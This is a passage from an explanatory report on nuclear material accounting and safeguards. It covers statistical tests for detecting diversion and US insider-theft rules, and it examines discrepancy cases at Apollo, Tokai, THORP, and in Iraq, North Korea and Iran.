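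### An adversary who chooses the timing

A thief who knows which test the inspectors use can plan the removals around it. Avenhaus analysed this as a game in which the operator removes a fixed total of material, dividing it among several periods to minimise the chance of detection. The inspector chooses the test that maximises that chance, within a limit on false alarms, and makes one decision at the end.

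The best test in this game is to add up all the balances, which means ignoring every inventory between the first and the last. Avenhaus credits the result partly to *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, his earlier work with John Jaech of Exxon Nuclear. As the title suggests, the question also arises when an operator divides a plant into several areas. Transfers between the areas cancel in the total, just as the intermediate inventories do.

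Subdividing a balance period can make detection less likely. Suppose an operator wants to take 8 kg over two half-years whose balances are independent, with σMUF of 3 and 4 kg. The σMUF for the full year is then √(3² + 4²), or 5 kg. The table compares a single test on the full-year total with separate tests on the two half-years, each approach having an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| How the operator divides the 8 kg | Test on the total | Two separate tests |
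|---|---|---|
| All in the first half-year | 48% | 77% |
| All in the second half-year | 48% | 53% |
| 2.9 kg in the first, 5.1 kg in the second | 48% | 37% |

Separate tests are better against an operator who takes everything at once. But an operator who knows about them can divide the removals in proportion to the variances, 9 to 16, and hide more of the loss where the measurements are worse. This doesn't help against a test of the total, which includes the same 8 kg however the operator divides them. The total is also the inspector's best test against the 9-to-16 split, so neither side can improve its result by changing its plan, which is the mathematical condition for a solution to the game.

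The result depends on two assumptions in the game. Detection in December counts as much as detection in January, so the inspector gains nothing by finding the loss early. The inspector also doesn't know the likely pattern of removals. If inspectors knew that the operator would take everything in the first half-year, they should test the balance for that period by itself.

Avenhaus treated early detection as a separate goal and found it much harder to optimise. The average time to detection is hard to define over a fixed year because some losses are never detected. If an analyst counts only the detected losses, more frequent inventories do not always shorten the average. An analyst can instead assume that the plant runs forever and calculate the average number of balances before an alarm. If results are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent per balance, a plant with no diversion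 would have one false alarm every 100 balances on average. But Avenhaus objected that non-nuclear-weapon states wanted the IAEA to confirm at regular dates that nothing had been diverted, and a test without an end date does not provide that.

Avenhaus (1984) had an explicit solution for the fixed period but only a general framework for open-ended monitoring. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept in return for a higher chance of detection, because mathematics cannot settle that. Avenhaus quotes a 1981 IAEA safeguards paper that said timeliness never received the same importance as detection sensitivity. He wanted politicians, safeguards authorities and plant operators to specify the trade-off more carefully.

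Inspectors can reasonably use both kinds of test. The yearly total gives the best protection against an operator who plans around the inspection, and weekly balances can reveal a large removal while there is still time to respond. Weekly records also help investigators find out when the material disappeared.

### The American rules for insider theft

The United States gives more weight to speed in its domestic rules (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 74). The strictest requirements apply to plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that hold large amounts of strategic material, meaning plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. These requirements are meant to detect insider theft of five "formula kilograms". A plant calculates formula kilograms by adding the weight of uranium-235 in the enriched uranium to 2.5 times the combined weight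 of plutonium and uranium-233. Five formula kilograms equal 5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium, and the plutonium figure is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for that element.

For each unit process, the plant needs a test with at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the abrupt loss of this amount. The deadline is three working days for material that a thief could use directly in an explosive and carry away without attracting attention, and seven calendar days for other strategic material. The plant must also investigate differences that exceed both 25 grams and three standard deviations. For slow removal, the plant must analyze trends in each unit's results, but the rules set no detection probability.

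The abrupt-loss standard is demanding for a plant as large as Rokkasho. Detecting a loss of 2 kg of plutonium with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires a σMUF of no more than 0.61 kg. With a 1 percent measurement error, the plant could process only about 61 kg per balance, or three days' throughput. Even that limit leaves no allowance for errors in measuring the material still in process, so an operator would have to measure more accurately or divide the plant into smaller units.

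The rules also require plants to resolve alarms within NRC-approved time limits and to report any that remain unresolved. If the estimated abrupt loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the plant must normally suspend the processing involved and notify the NRC within 24 hours. Prompt investigation also matters because, according to Pillay's manual, some inputs and wastes are no longer available in their original form at the end of a period, so staff cannot remeasure them.

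### Using process data as evidence

Plants already collect readings that their accountants do not need for the balance, such as tank levels, temperatures, flow rates and power consumption. Process monitoring uses these readings to look for unusual activity between balances. For example, a falling level in a tank that should be closed can reveal a loss within minutes.

The reading does not show how much plutonium has gone, however, because a level sensor cannot measure concentration. Someone who replaced the solution with the same volume of acid would leave the level unchanged. To detect the substitution, staff would have to notice the change in density or analyse another sample.

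Computer programs can look for subtler patterns in several readings at once. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulated an enrichment plant that supplied low enriched uranium to civilian customers. The detection program used only the time between shipments and the plant's average power use. It learned the normal patterns from 1,000 shipments, then used a version of Page's test to look for changes. In the simulated diversion, the plant secretly made 1 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium during about one shipment in five, and raised its power slightly so that shipments would not take noticeably longer.

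The successful program multiplied time by power to estimate the enrichment work done for each shipment. In the simulation, a tonne of 3 percent enriched uranium took 3.43 units of work, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The secret production added 0.19 units, more than six standard deviations, although neither the time nor the power looked unusual by itself. Tests that examined the two separately performed poorly. Of the four methods Yılmaz and colleagues compared over 1,000 trials, only the program that multiplied them detected the diversion without a long delay.

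The simulation made the task easier than it would be at a real plant, since customers ordered only 3, 3.5 or 4 percent enrichment. By the simulation's figures, an order for 3.1 percent instead of 3 percent would also add about 0.19 units of work. The program could wrongly flag this order as a diversion, and an operator could use such an order to explain a real diversion. Inspectors would have to measure the shipment's enrichment to tell the difference.

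The program also needs a training period in which nobody is diverting material. If a state had been making the extra uranium from the beginning, the program would learn that level of power use as normal. A material balance does not depend on past behaviour in this way.

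## What happened when the books did not balance

When material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds the alarm threshold, an accountant knows only that something needs explaining. Operators and governments have had to explain several deficits large enough for one or more nuclear weapons. They traced some of the material to filters and glove boxes and, in one case, to the floor of a sealed cell. People still disagree about what happened to the uranium that went missing from a Pennsylvania plant sixty years ago.

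### Uranium missing from Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) started its plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The plant turned uranium hexafluoride into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel, and recovered uranium from scrap. The enriched uranium there belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the U.S. agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear energy.

In November 1965 a team from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) drew up a balance for the plant's whole history. The table gives the figures from the AEC's *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966).

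| Apollo plant, 1957 to October 1965 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Received | 14,693 |
| Shipped | 13,993 |
| In stock | 522 |
| **Missing** | **178** |
| Losses with a known cause | 84.2 |
| **Unexplained** | **93.8** |

The unexplained part was 0.64 percent of everything the plant had received. If all of it was high enriched uranium, it equaled nearly four of the IAEA's significant quantities. The team also counted low enriched uranium, so the amount directly usable in a weapon may have been smaller.

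The AEC had had plenty of warning. *Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials* (1967), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, says that in 1962 AEC staff found NUMEC could not tell which parts of the plant were losing uranium. The company had taken no physical inventory between March 1961 and May 1962. Over the next few years, the AEC alternately praised NUMEC's progress and complained about its records.

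In September 1964, the AEC counted 88 kg less uranium than the books listed for a single nuclear rocket fuel contract. NUMEC asked for time for a new accounting representative to settle in, and in December the two sides agreed to cancel the rest of the survey. When the company prepared to close the contract the following spring, another inventory showed a loss of 53 kg of uranium-235, worth about $735,000.

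NUMEC's bookkeeping made the loss hard to locate. Its staff generally recorded losses only when a contract closed, and then entered the amount they had estimated when bidding, so these entries did not show what had actually been lost during the work.

In 1955 the AEC had also chosen to rely on financial liability rather than rules, reasoning that a prudent business would look after uranium it had to pay for if lost, and that heavy criminal penalties would deter theft. NUMEC paid for the missing material, which compensated the owner but did not help establish where the uranium was.

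NUMEC first suggested that much of the missing material was in about 700 used air filters. It argued that measuring them would be complicated and expensive, and asked to record their contents as the difference between the contract's receipts and shipments. This estimate by difference would have removed the loss from the books, whatever its cause. The AEC refused. When its team later scanned 731 stored filters with a gamma-ray detector, it estimated that they held about 6.5 kg. NUMEC also dug up two waste pits and, by its own records, eventually recovered about 7.4 kg.

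The AEC team made its own list of the stock, with about 2,300 entries, and weighed 146 items chosen at random. It found six unexplained discrepancies, fewer than the twelve its sampling plan allowed. Laboratory analyses of 34 items agreed well with the labels in total, although individual batches of sludge and ash often differed a lot. A gross miscount of the stock was therefore an unlikely explanation.

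Most of the 84.2 kg with a known cause had left in waste. The team attributed 58 kg to liquid discharges, an estimate based on NUMEC's logs and an assumed average enrichment, and 16 kg to gas from the stacks. It added 5 kg for uranium carried out on shoes and laundry, based on experience at another plant. Even the explained losses were therefore partly guesswork, and nobody could measure them afterward.

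Ordinary measurement error could account for some of the remaining 93.8 kg. The IAEA now expects an uncertainty of 0.3 percent at a uranium fuel factory. If a plant with that uncertainty had made the same error throughout the eight years, the standard deviation would have been about 44 kg, so 93.8 kg would be just over two standard deviations. NUMEC almost certainly measured less accurately, because it did unusual, dusty work and had a large backlog of mixed scrap. The AEC team considered the total loss larger than at comparable plants, but not unexpected in the circumstances.

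The team found no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out. It took some comfort that nobody had ever reported an identifiable container missing. That is weak reassurance, because the plant handled powder and solutions, which a thief could have put in an unlisted container.

The AEC also did not independently check what NUMEC shipped, including its deliveries under 28 foreign contracts. In *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents he introduced for the National Security Archive, Roger Mattson describes a February 1966 briefing for the AEC's commissioners. Their staff acknowledged that a company colluding with a foreign government could ship more than it recorded, and that a system based on a presumption of honesty might not reveal this. An unrecorded shipment would still have left a deficit at Apollo. The AEC had found a deficit there, but it could not tell whether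 a secret shipment or a leaking drain had caused it.

It was also slow to investigate a possible theft. The AEC told Congress in 1966 that an inquiry by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was not warranted without evidence or suspicion of a crime. The FBI interviewed NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, that June about his dealings with Israel, but did not ask him about the missing uranium. A wide-ranging criminal investigation began only in 1976, more than a decade after the shortage came to light.

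The General Accounting Office put NUMEC's cumulative losses at about 260 kg by the end of 1966, including those with a known cause, but could not determine where the material had gone because the records were too poor. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that inventories through 1968 showed still larger unexplained losses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later told the FBI that 337 kg would remain unaccounted for after the plant was dismantled. Some of that shortfall arose under a later owner.

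The suspicion that the uranium went to Israel's weapons programme rests mostly on evidence from outside the accounts. Four Israelis with links to Israeli intelligence visited the plant in September 1968. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck one night in 1965. Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, wrote in his diary that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had found American uranium near the Israeli nuclear centre at Dimona. According to Mattson, it was enriched to 97.7 percent, a level that only one American plant produced, for naval reactor fuel of the kind NUMEC processed.

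If the report about Dimona is right, it is much better evidence than the MUF, because isotopic composition can identify where material came from. But the CIA has not released the laboratory results, and the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that government investigators saw no meaningful link between the traces and NUMEC's uranium. Mattson rejects Hersh's account. The traces also could not show how much uranium had left Apollo.

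Shapiro told the FBI in 1977 that he knew of no diversion. The Justice Department never prosecuted him, and he died in 2016. Mattson considers the evidence of a diversion "strong but not incontrovertible". Congress's auditors reexamined the case in a secret 1978 review. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010), the review only highlights the mystery.

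The affair changed American nuclear material accounting. In 1966 the AEC decided to rely less on the financial value of the material, and in January 1967 it approved rules that required some licensees to keep written accounting procedures and take a physical inventory at least once a year.

### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

The operator of a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, had a good idea from the beginning where its missing material was. The state-owned company PNC opened the plant in 1988 to make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Lyman recounts that staff soon noticed unusually large amounts of powder sticking to the equipment and collecting in cracks and corners.

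PNC and specialists from Los Alamos built a detector system to measure this hold-up through the walls of the glove boxes. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. Random errors would have made MUF rise in some periods and fall in others. A deficit that keeps growing suggests a lasting cause, such as hold-up, a biased instrument or repeated theft.

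The detectors could not show which it was, because their overall uncertainty was about 15 percent. If that is one standard deviation, it amounts to about 10 kg on a reading of 69 kg. If 8 kg had been stolen and the equipment really held 61 kg, the shortage would have been only 0.77 standard deviations, and a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have had about a 19 percent chance of detecting it.

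The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted, and the dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the plutonium and replaced old glove boxes with new ones designed to trap less powder. The work cost $100 million. In November 1996 the company announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

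At least 59 kg had therefore been in the plant all along, which is strong evidence that hold-up was the main cause. The remainder, given only as "less than 10 kg", was small compared with 69 kg but could still include a full significant quantity.

Scrap at the same site caused a longer dispute. It had built up over decades of fuel research and production and, according to press reports, contained between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was contaminated with moisture or light elements, which produce extra neutrons when alpha particles from the plutonium strike them. The neutron counters therefore had uncertainties of 10 to 50 percent on the worst material, compared with the 4 percent that the IAEA expects for scrap. Even at 10 percent, the standard deviation for 150 kg would be 15 kg, and a loss would have to reach about 49 kg before inspectors could be 95 percent sure of detecting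 it.

The IAEA wanted PNC to purify the scrap so that a small sample would represent the whole batch. They did not reach a formal agreement until 1998, when the IAEA announced a five-year programme. Lyman, writing in 2005, could find no public account of the programme's outcome.

### A shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant

Tokai also had a reprocessing plant, which had been separating plutonium from spent fuel since 1977. In January 2003 Japan announced that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel was supposed to contain. The shortfall was nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had handled, which implies a total of about 7 tonnes.

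The 206 kg was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference. For spent fuel, the shipper's figure is only the reactor operator's calculation. If that calculation is too high, the receiving plant appears to have lost plutonium that never existed. The difference can also include real losses before the first measurement, such as plutonium left in the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel.

A few months later, Japan gave a new breakdown:

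| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Discarded with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 |
| Left in the metal fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| **Total** | **206** |

Lyman questions how officials could arrive at such precise figures. The decay figure is the easiest to check. If a tenth of the 7 tonnes was plutonium-241 when the amount was calculated at the reactors, about 29 kg would have decayed within eleven months. That is quite plausible, although Lyman points out that the exact amount depends on the isotopic composition, which is uncertain.

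The 118 kg in liquid waste and metal tubes is harder to accept without the underlying measurements. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25 percent for a separate waste store. The same percentage of 118 kg would be about 30 kg, or nearly four significant quantities. If officials had calculated any of the waste from the size of the gap, that part of the explanation would be worthless, but Lyman's account does not establish that they did.

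The remaining 59 kg is less than 1 percent of the plant's total throughput, so a small, constant error in measurements or reactor calculations could explain it, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. By the time of the announcement, Tokai had been operating for over 25 years, and nobody could remeasure the original fuel. The waste still existed, but measuring it more accurately could only have reduced the uncertainty.

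### The leak at THORP

At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, a large amount of plutonium leaked out of the process through a broken pipe. THORP, run by British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) and its subsidiary British Nuclear Group, dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and sent the liquid to one of two accountancy tanks, where staff weighed and sampled it to measure how much uranium and plutonium the plant had received.

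The tanks hung from the ceiling of a shielded cell that nobody could enter. Designers had planned restraints to stop the tanks from swaying, but the plant was built without them. After about 800,000 cycles of vibration over 11 years, a feed pipe cracked just above one of the tanks. The leak probably began in July 2004 and became much worse on 15 January 2005.

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, published a detailed account of the company's own inquiry. The table lists the warning signs the inquiry found and what staff did about them.

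| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Shipper/receiver difference of 0.59%, outside the normal ±0.45% | Staff considered it insignificant |
| 28 August 2004 | 50.1 grams of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's sump | The laboratory faxed the result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it |
| November 2004 | 9 grams per litre in a second sump | No recorded action |
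| 15 January 2005 | Sump level up 8 cm, cell temperature up 3°C | The level reading returned to normal, and operators did not usually watch the temperature |
| February 2005 | 61 grams per litre in the second sump | No recorded action |
| 17 March 2005 | Shipper/receiver difference of 3% for the second batch of fuel | Staff suspected a calculation error, and work continued |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences of 3.9% and 9% for the first and third batches | Managers had the old sump results traced and requested a camera inspection |

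Managers had scheduled the inspection for the weekend of 16 April, but the people running the plant did not know why it was urgent and postponed it. The camera found the liquid on 20 April. About 83 cubic metres had collected on the floor.

The sump samples had provided evidence of a leak months before the accounts did, but people did not look for one until the accounts showed a discrepancy. The liquid escaped before reaching the tank where the plant measured its input, so a balance that began with this measurement could have closed perfectly despite the leak. The shipper's calculation for the reactors' fuel was the accountants' only independent estimate of how much should have arrived.

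The plant kept running for more than a month after the 3 percent discrepancy appeared, while safeguards staff rechecked the figures. *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a US Department of Energy bulletin on the accident, blamed a "new plant" culture. Staff at every level thought that an all-welded plant could not lose so much material, so they assumed the mistake was in the paperwork. They also trusted the sump alarm to warn them of a leak. The level gauge had produced more than 100 false alarms in nine months, and when the camera went in, the gauge was showing a normal level because its air supply was wrongly set.

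Lyman finds the company's defence hard to reconcile with its earlier claims. The company's review of the leak said the accounting system provided overall balances and was not designed to track material in near real time. Yet the company and Euratom officials had described the near-real-time system as fully operational in 2001. Euratom also had independent access to process data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman finds no sign that its inspectors noticed the leak any sooner.

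The investigation left little doubt about the cause. None of the liquid escaped from the steel-lined cell, and the plant pumped it back into the process. The regulator still prosecuted, and Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report* gives the fine as £500,000 plus costs.

The amount of plutonium that had been on the floor is less certain. Lyman gives 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* gives the regulator's later figures as 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium. The two plutonium estimates differ by about 30 kg, or almost four significant quantities, though nobody suggested that any had been stolen.

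### Britain's published figures and apparent gains

Two months before the leak came to light, an annual audit at Sellafield found 29.6 kg of plutonium "material unaccounted for" (MUF), or 3.7 significant quantities. BNFL said at the time that the figure did not mean anyone had removed material, and called THORP's statistical measurement and control systems the most advanced in the world.

The company was right that a MUF of this size need not be a loss. With the 1 percent measurement uncertainty that the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, 29.6 kg would fall below an alarm threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate if the plant handled more than about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium in the period. When a member of parliament asked what weight of missing material the government considered acceptable, the minister Nigel Griffiths also attributed MUF primarily to measurement uncertainty. His written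 answer (Hansard, 2004) referred to the IAEA's standards, which are percentages rather than weights.

Plants also report gains, which can alarm the public more than losses because measuring plutonium cannot create more of it. If nothing is missing and the instruments have no bias, about half of all balances should show a gain (a negative MUF). A plant with a σMUF of 20 kg would show a gain of 20 kg or more in about one year in six.

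Recovered hold-up also produces gains. The 59 kg from PNC's glove boxes would have appeared as a gain if the company had already written it off. If a reactor operator underestimates the plutonium in spent fuel, the reprocessing plant will show an apparent gain. Forgetting to record a delivery also creates an apparent gain.

An apparent gain does not rule out theft. If measurement error alone would have given a MUF of −20 kg and somebody took 8 kg, the plant would report −12 kg, still an apparent gain. Adding up the figures for several years can make a steady loss easier to see. The signs in British figures may be reversed, because the country's nuclear regulator has described positive differences as apparent gains and negative ones as apparent losses, the opposite of the IAEA's convention.

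### What it took to close the gap

When a deficit reflected real material rather than an error in the figures, the material still existed somewhere and investigators could look for it. The plutonium at the Tokai fuel plant was still in the glove boxes after six years, and the liquid at THORP was still on the floor after nine months. When staff collected the material, the discrepancy shrank. A mistaken belief about the cause delayed the search but did not remove the deficit, which at THORP grew with each new batch of fuel that passed through the broken pipe.

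Explanations were much less convincing where the plant had thrown the material away. Nobody could recover what Apollo had sent down the drain years before, and Japan accounted for most of the 206 kg with estimates of waste and decay. Recovering and weighing the material can rule out a theft of a few kilograms, but an estimate can only show that an innocent explanation is possible.

Lyman concludes from such cases that the response to a discrepancy is "anything but timely". He blames the IAEA's reluctance to treat an unresolved discrepancy as a violation, which has left some open for years or decades. In another case, Euratom reported an unacceptable MUF for plutonium at France's Cadarache fuel plant in 2002. The operator eventually attributed it to differences between its own and the inspectors' measurements, and to poorly documented old material. Euratom did not accept the explanation until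 2004.

The Tokai fuel plant took more than two years to resolve its material unaccounted for (MUF) after the public learned of it, and staff had known about the hold-up, the material left in process equipment, since soon after the plant opened. Delays this long defeat the purpose of the IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion of unirradiated plutonium within one month.

A thief at Tokai could have taken advantage of this. Everyone expected powder to stick to the equipment, so a further 8 kg of missing plutonium would have looked like more stuck powder until PNC opened the glove boxes. THORP's staff similarly blamed the paperwork at first, and that explanation would have seemed just as plausible to them if somebody had been deliberately removing the liquid through the pipe.

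There is no evidence that anyone did this at Tokai or THORP. The critics argue that the accounts alone could not have ruled it out during the inquiries. The operators had good reasons to hesitate, because cleaning out a plutonium plant exposes workers to radiation and each day that THORP was closed reportedly cost £1 million. If inspectors demanded a shutdown over every discrepancy, they would soon be ordering shutdowns because of measurement errors.

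Regulators can reasonably expect an operator to investigate within a fixed time, before the evidence is lost. The American rules for insider theft require this of the plants they cover. The IAEA depends more on cooperation. Lyman quotes the team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho, who considered "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. PNC was a civilian company in a state that wanted to be trusted, and it still refused to open its glove boxes until the dispute became public. A government that was diverting plutonium would have much stronger reasons to refuse.

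## Undeclared material and broken continuity of knowledge

The shortages at Apollo, Tokai and THORP came to light because somebody had recorded the material. A state can also keep nuclear material out of the books from the start. Suppose the state with the plutonium fuel plant secretly makes another 8 kg of plutonium somewhere else. This plutonium is in neither the plant's book inventory nor the stock that inspectors count there, so MUF is still 0.8 kg. More accurate scales would reduce the uncertainty in that figure but would not reveal the secret plutonium.

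Safeguards staff therefore distinguish between a correct declaration, in which the amounts are true, and a complete one, which includes everything the state has to declare. A material balance tests correctness, but it can test completeness only if the undeclared material was once in a declared account, for example if the state took it from a declared store.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors found nothing wrong with its accounts. Its declared high enriched uranium was in the fuel of research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors counted the fuel elements about every six months and found that they matched the records.

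After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave IAEA inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors found that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that separate isotopes by bending beams of ions in a magnetic field. The United States had used calutrons for its first uranium bomb and later abandoned them as inefficient. Iraq had installed some at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was also developing centrifuges. At Tuwaitha, scientists had secretly irradiated uranium and separated a few grams of plutonium close to the buildings that inspectors visited. Inspectors had not seen this work because routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared plants.

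After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract the high enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make one bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found none missing. Allied bombing stopped the programme in January 1991. Inspectors could not have discovered the calutrons by counting this fuel, but if Iraq had extracted the uranium, their next count would have shown a deficit, perhaps too late to prevent a weapon.

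The IAEA had a legal basis for looking further, because INFCIRC/153 also covers material that a state has failed to declare. But inspectors had few ways to detect a secret plant and little access to places where one might be.

### Searching for what is missing from the declaration

In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, which a state may accept on top of its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must report activities that the nuclear accounts leave out, such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site for other work.

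Inspectors often take environmental samples on these visits. Handling uranium or plutonium spreads dust that is very hard to clean up completely, so inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 5 percent, a particle at 20 percent needs an explanation. But the particle does not show how much uranium was there, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment.

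Plutonium samples can also show when somebody separated the material. Reprocessing removes americium, and plutonium-241 then decays into new americium-241 at a known rate. After t years, the ratio of the two is approximately:

**americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1**

After plutonium is separated from spent fuel, its plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the separation took place. The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The plutonium in the IAEA's samples had several different ages, and the agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least three times. It could not tell from the samples how much plutonium North Korea had made. When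 inspectors asked in 1993 to visit two sites where they suspected that waste was hidden, North Korea refused.

Inspectors cannot swab every building, so analysts work out the possible routes to a weapon for each state with an IAEA safeguards agreement. There were 191 such states as of 30 June 2025. One route might be to mine uranium, convert it and enrich it in a secret plant. The analysts judge which steps the state could carry out and how quickly, and look for evidence of them in satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. They use the results to plan inspections, which may mean more visits to some plants and fewer to others.

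State-level assessment can reveal a plant that no material balance covers, but it lacks some of the objectivity that Avenhaus admired in accounts. Two analysts can disagree about a satellite photograph, and a rival government may supply false information. The IAEA's annual findings reflect this difference in evidence. For a state without an Additional Protocol, the agency normally concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use. To conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use, it needs the protocol in force and a broader evaluation that finds no sign of undeclared material or activities.

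### Keeping an old measurement useful

Inspectors also have to know what happens to declared material between their visits. When they return to a can of plutonium they measured a year earlier, the old measurement is useful only if nobody has opened or exchanged the can. Safeguards staff call unbroken evidence of this "continuity of knowledge", and they get it mostly from seals and cameras.

The IAEA's traditional metal seal consists of a wire and a small two-part cap. An inspector threads the wire through the fastening on a container or door and locks the ends inside the cap, which has unique marks on its inner surface. At a later visit the inspector removes the seal, and staff in Vienna compare the marks with an earlier photograph. Some newer seals use a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any opening. Anyone with a pair of cutters can open a sealed container, but inspectors will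 be able to tell from the seal that it was opened.

Cameras cover places where staff have to keep moving things, such as a spent fuel pool. If removing a fuel cask takes at least an hour and the camera takes a picture every ten minutes, several pictures should show the cask.

In the earlier store of 200 cans, inspectors had to check 88 for a 90 percent chance of noticing that somebody had emptied four. If they then seal the store and find the seal intact a year later, they may need to remeasure only a few. If the seal is broken, they cannot conclude that anything is missing, but they have to check 88 cans again. An intact seal also does not improve the original measurement, so if an operator put a false weight on a can before the inspectors sealed the store, that weight is still false a year later.

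Accountants also rely on inspectors to check a plant's design, because a hidden pipe in a reprocessing plant could carry solution away before staff measured it, as the broken pipe at THORP did by accident. Inspectors compare the building with the operator's drawings, preferably during construction, before concrete covers the pipes. The IAEA wants design information as soon as a state decides to build. An older rule, which Iran went back to in 2021, normally requires it only 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

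Inspectors can often fill a gap in these records by measuring the stock again, but they cannot observe production that has already happened. Iran stopped allowing inspectors into its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed the IAEA's remaining equipment for monitoring them in June 2022. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the resulting loss of knowledge about centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate as irreversible.

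### Uranium missing from a Tehran laboratory

In Iran's case, a material balance also served as evidence about undeclared work. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran carried out undeclared experiments in converting uranium and making uranium metal. After the programme came to light, Iran declared in 2003 and 2004 how much uranium was in the solid waste from this work.

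The waste later went to a conversion plant at Isfahan, where workers dissolved it along with some metal. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the declared amount as 302.7 kg of natural uranium. The solution was easier to measure than the solids, and in March 2022 inspectors found that the amount they had verified did not match the declared amount.

Iran corrected its reports in February 2024, lowering the reported amount of uranium in the waste. This balanced the Isfahan account but left a shortfall in the laboratory's account. Suppose the experiments had used 100 kg, and Iran had listed 30 kg as metal and 70 kg as waste. If the waste really held 65 kg, correcting the entry leaves 5 kg unaccounted for. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the actual shortfall, and later that year it said the amount was larger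 than it had first reported. Iran replied that the calculation was wrong and that the Isfahan reports needed revising again, but the IAEA declined to reopen them.

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes the IAEA's assessment that the laboratory had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal. The agency also assessed that some of this metal went to Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, and that Iranian scientists used it there in 2003 in small explosive devices that release neutrons to start the chain reaction in a bomb. The agency could not tell whether the uranium was still missing, had been used up or had been mixed with declared material.

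The missing ten kilograms of uranium metal matters as evidence that Iran's declaration was incomplete. Even a small discrepancy is enough to suggest this if measurement error cannot explain it. Ten kilograms is a thousandth of a significant quantity of natural uranium, so an inspector concerned only with whether Iran could make a bomb from the missing metal would ignore it.

Iran's mission in Vienna rejected the finding, writing in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the material at the laboratory had been under IAEA seal since 2003, that inspectors had verified it repeatedly, and that there was no imbalance. The seals are good evidence that nobody removed uranium from the waste after 2003, but they cannot show that Iran had originally declared the right amount. If the seals held, the waste already contained less uranium than Iran had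 declared when the inspectors sealed it, which is consistent with Iran's 2024 correction.

The mission also objected that the agency relied on documents from Israel that Iran considers forged. This objection is serious for the account of what happened at Lavisan-Shian, but much less so for the balance, which rests on Iran's reports and the measurements at Isfahan. The balance cannot show where the metal went, however, because an unrecorded discard in the 1990s would leave the same gap. According to the Iran Times, an earlier inventory had found about 40 pounds (18 kg) less uranium than the laboratory's records listed, and Iran said it no longer had the relevant documents.

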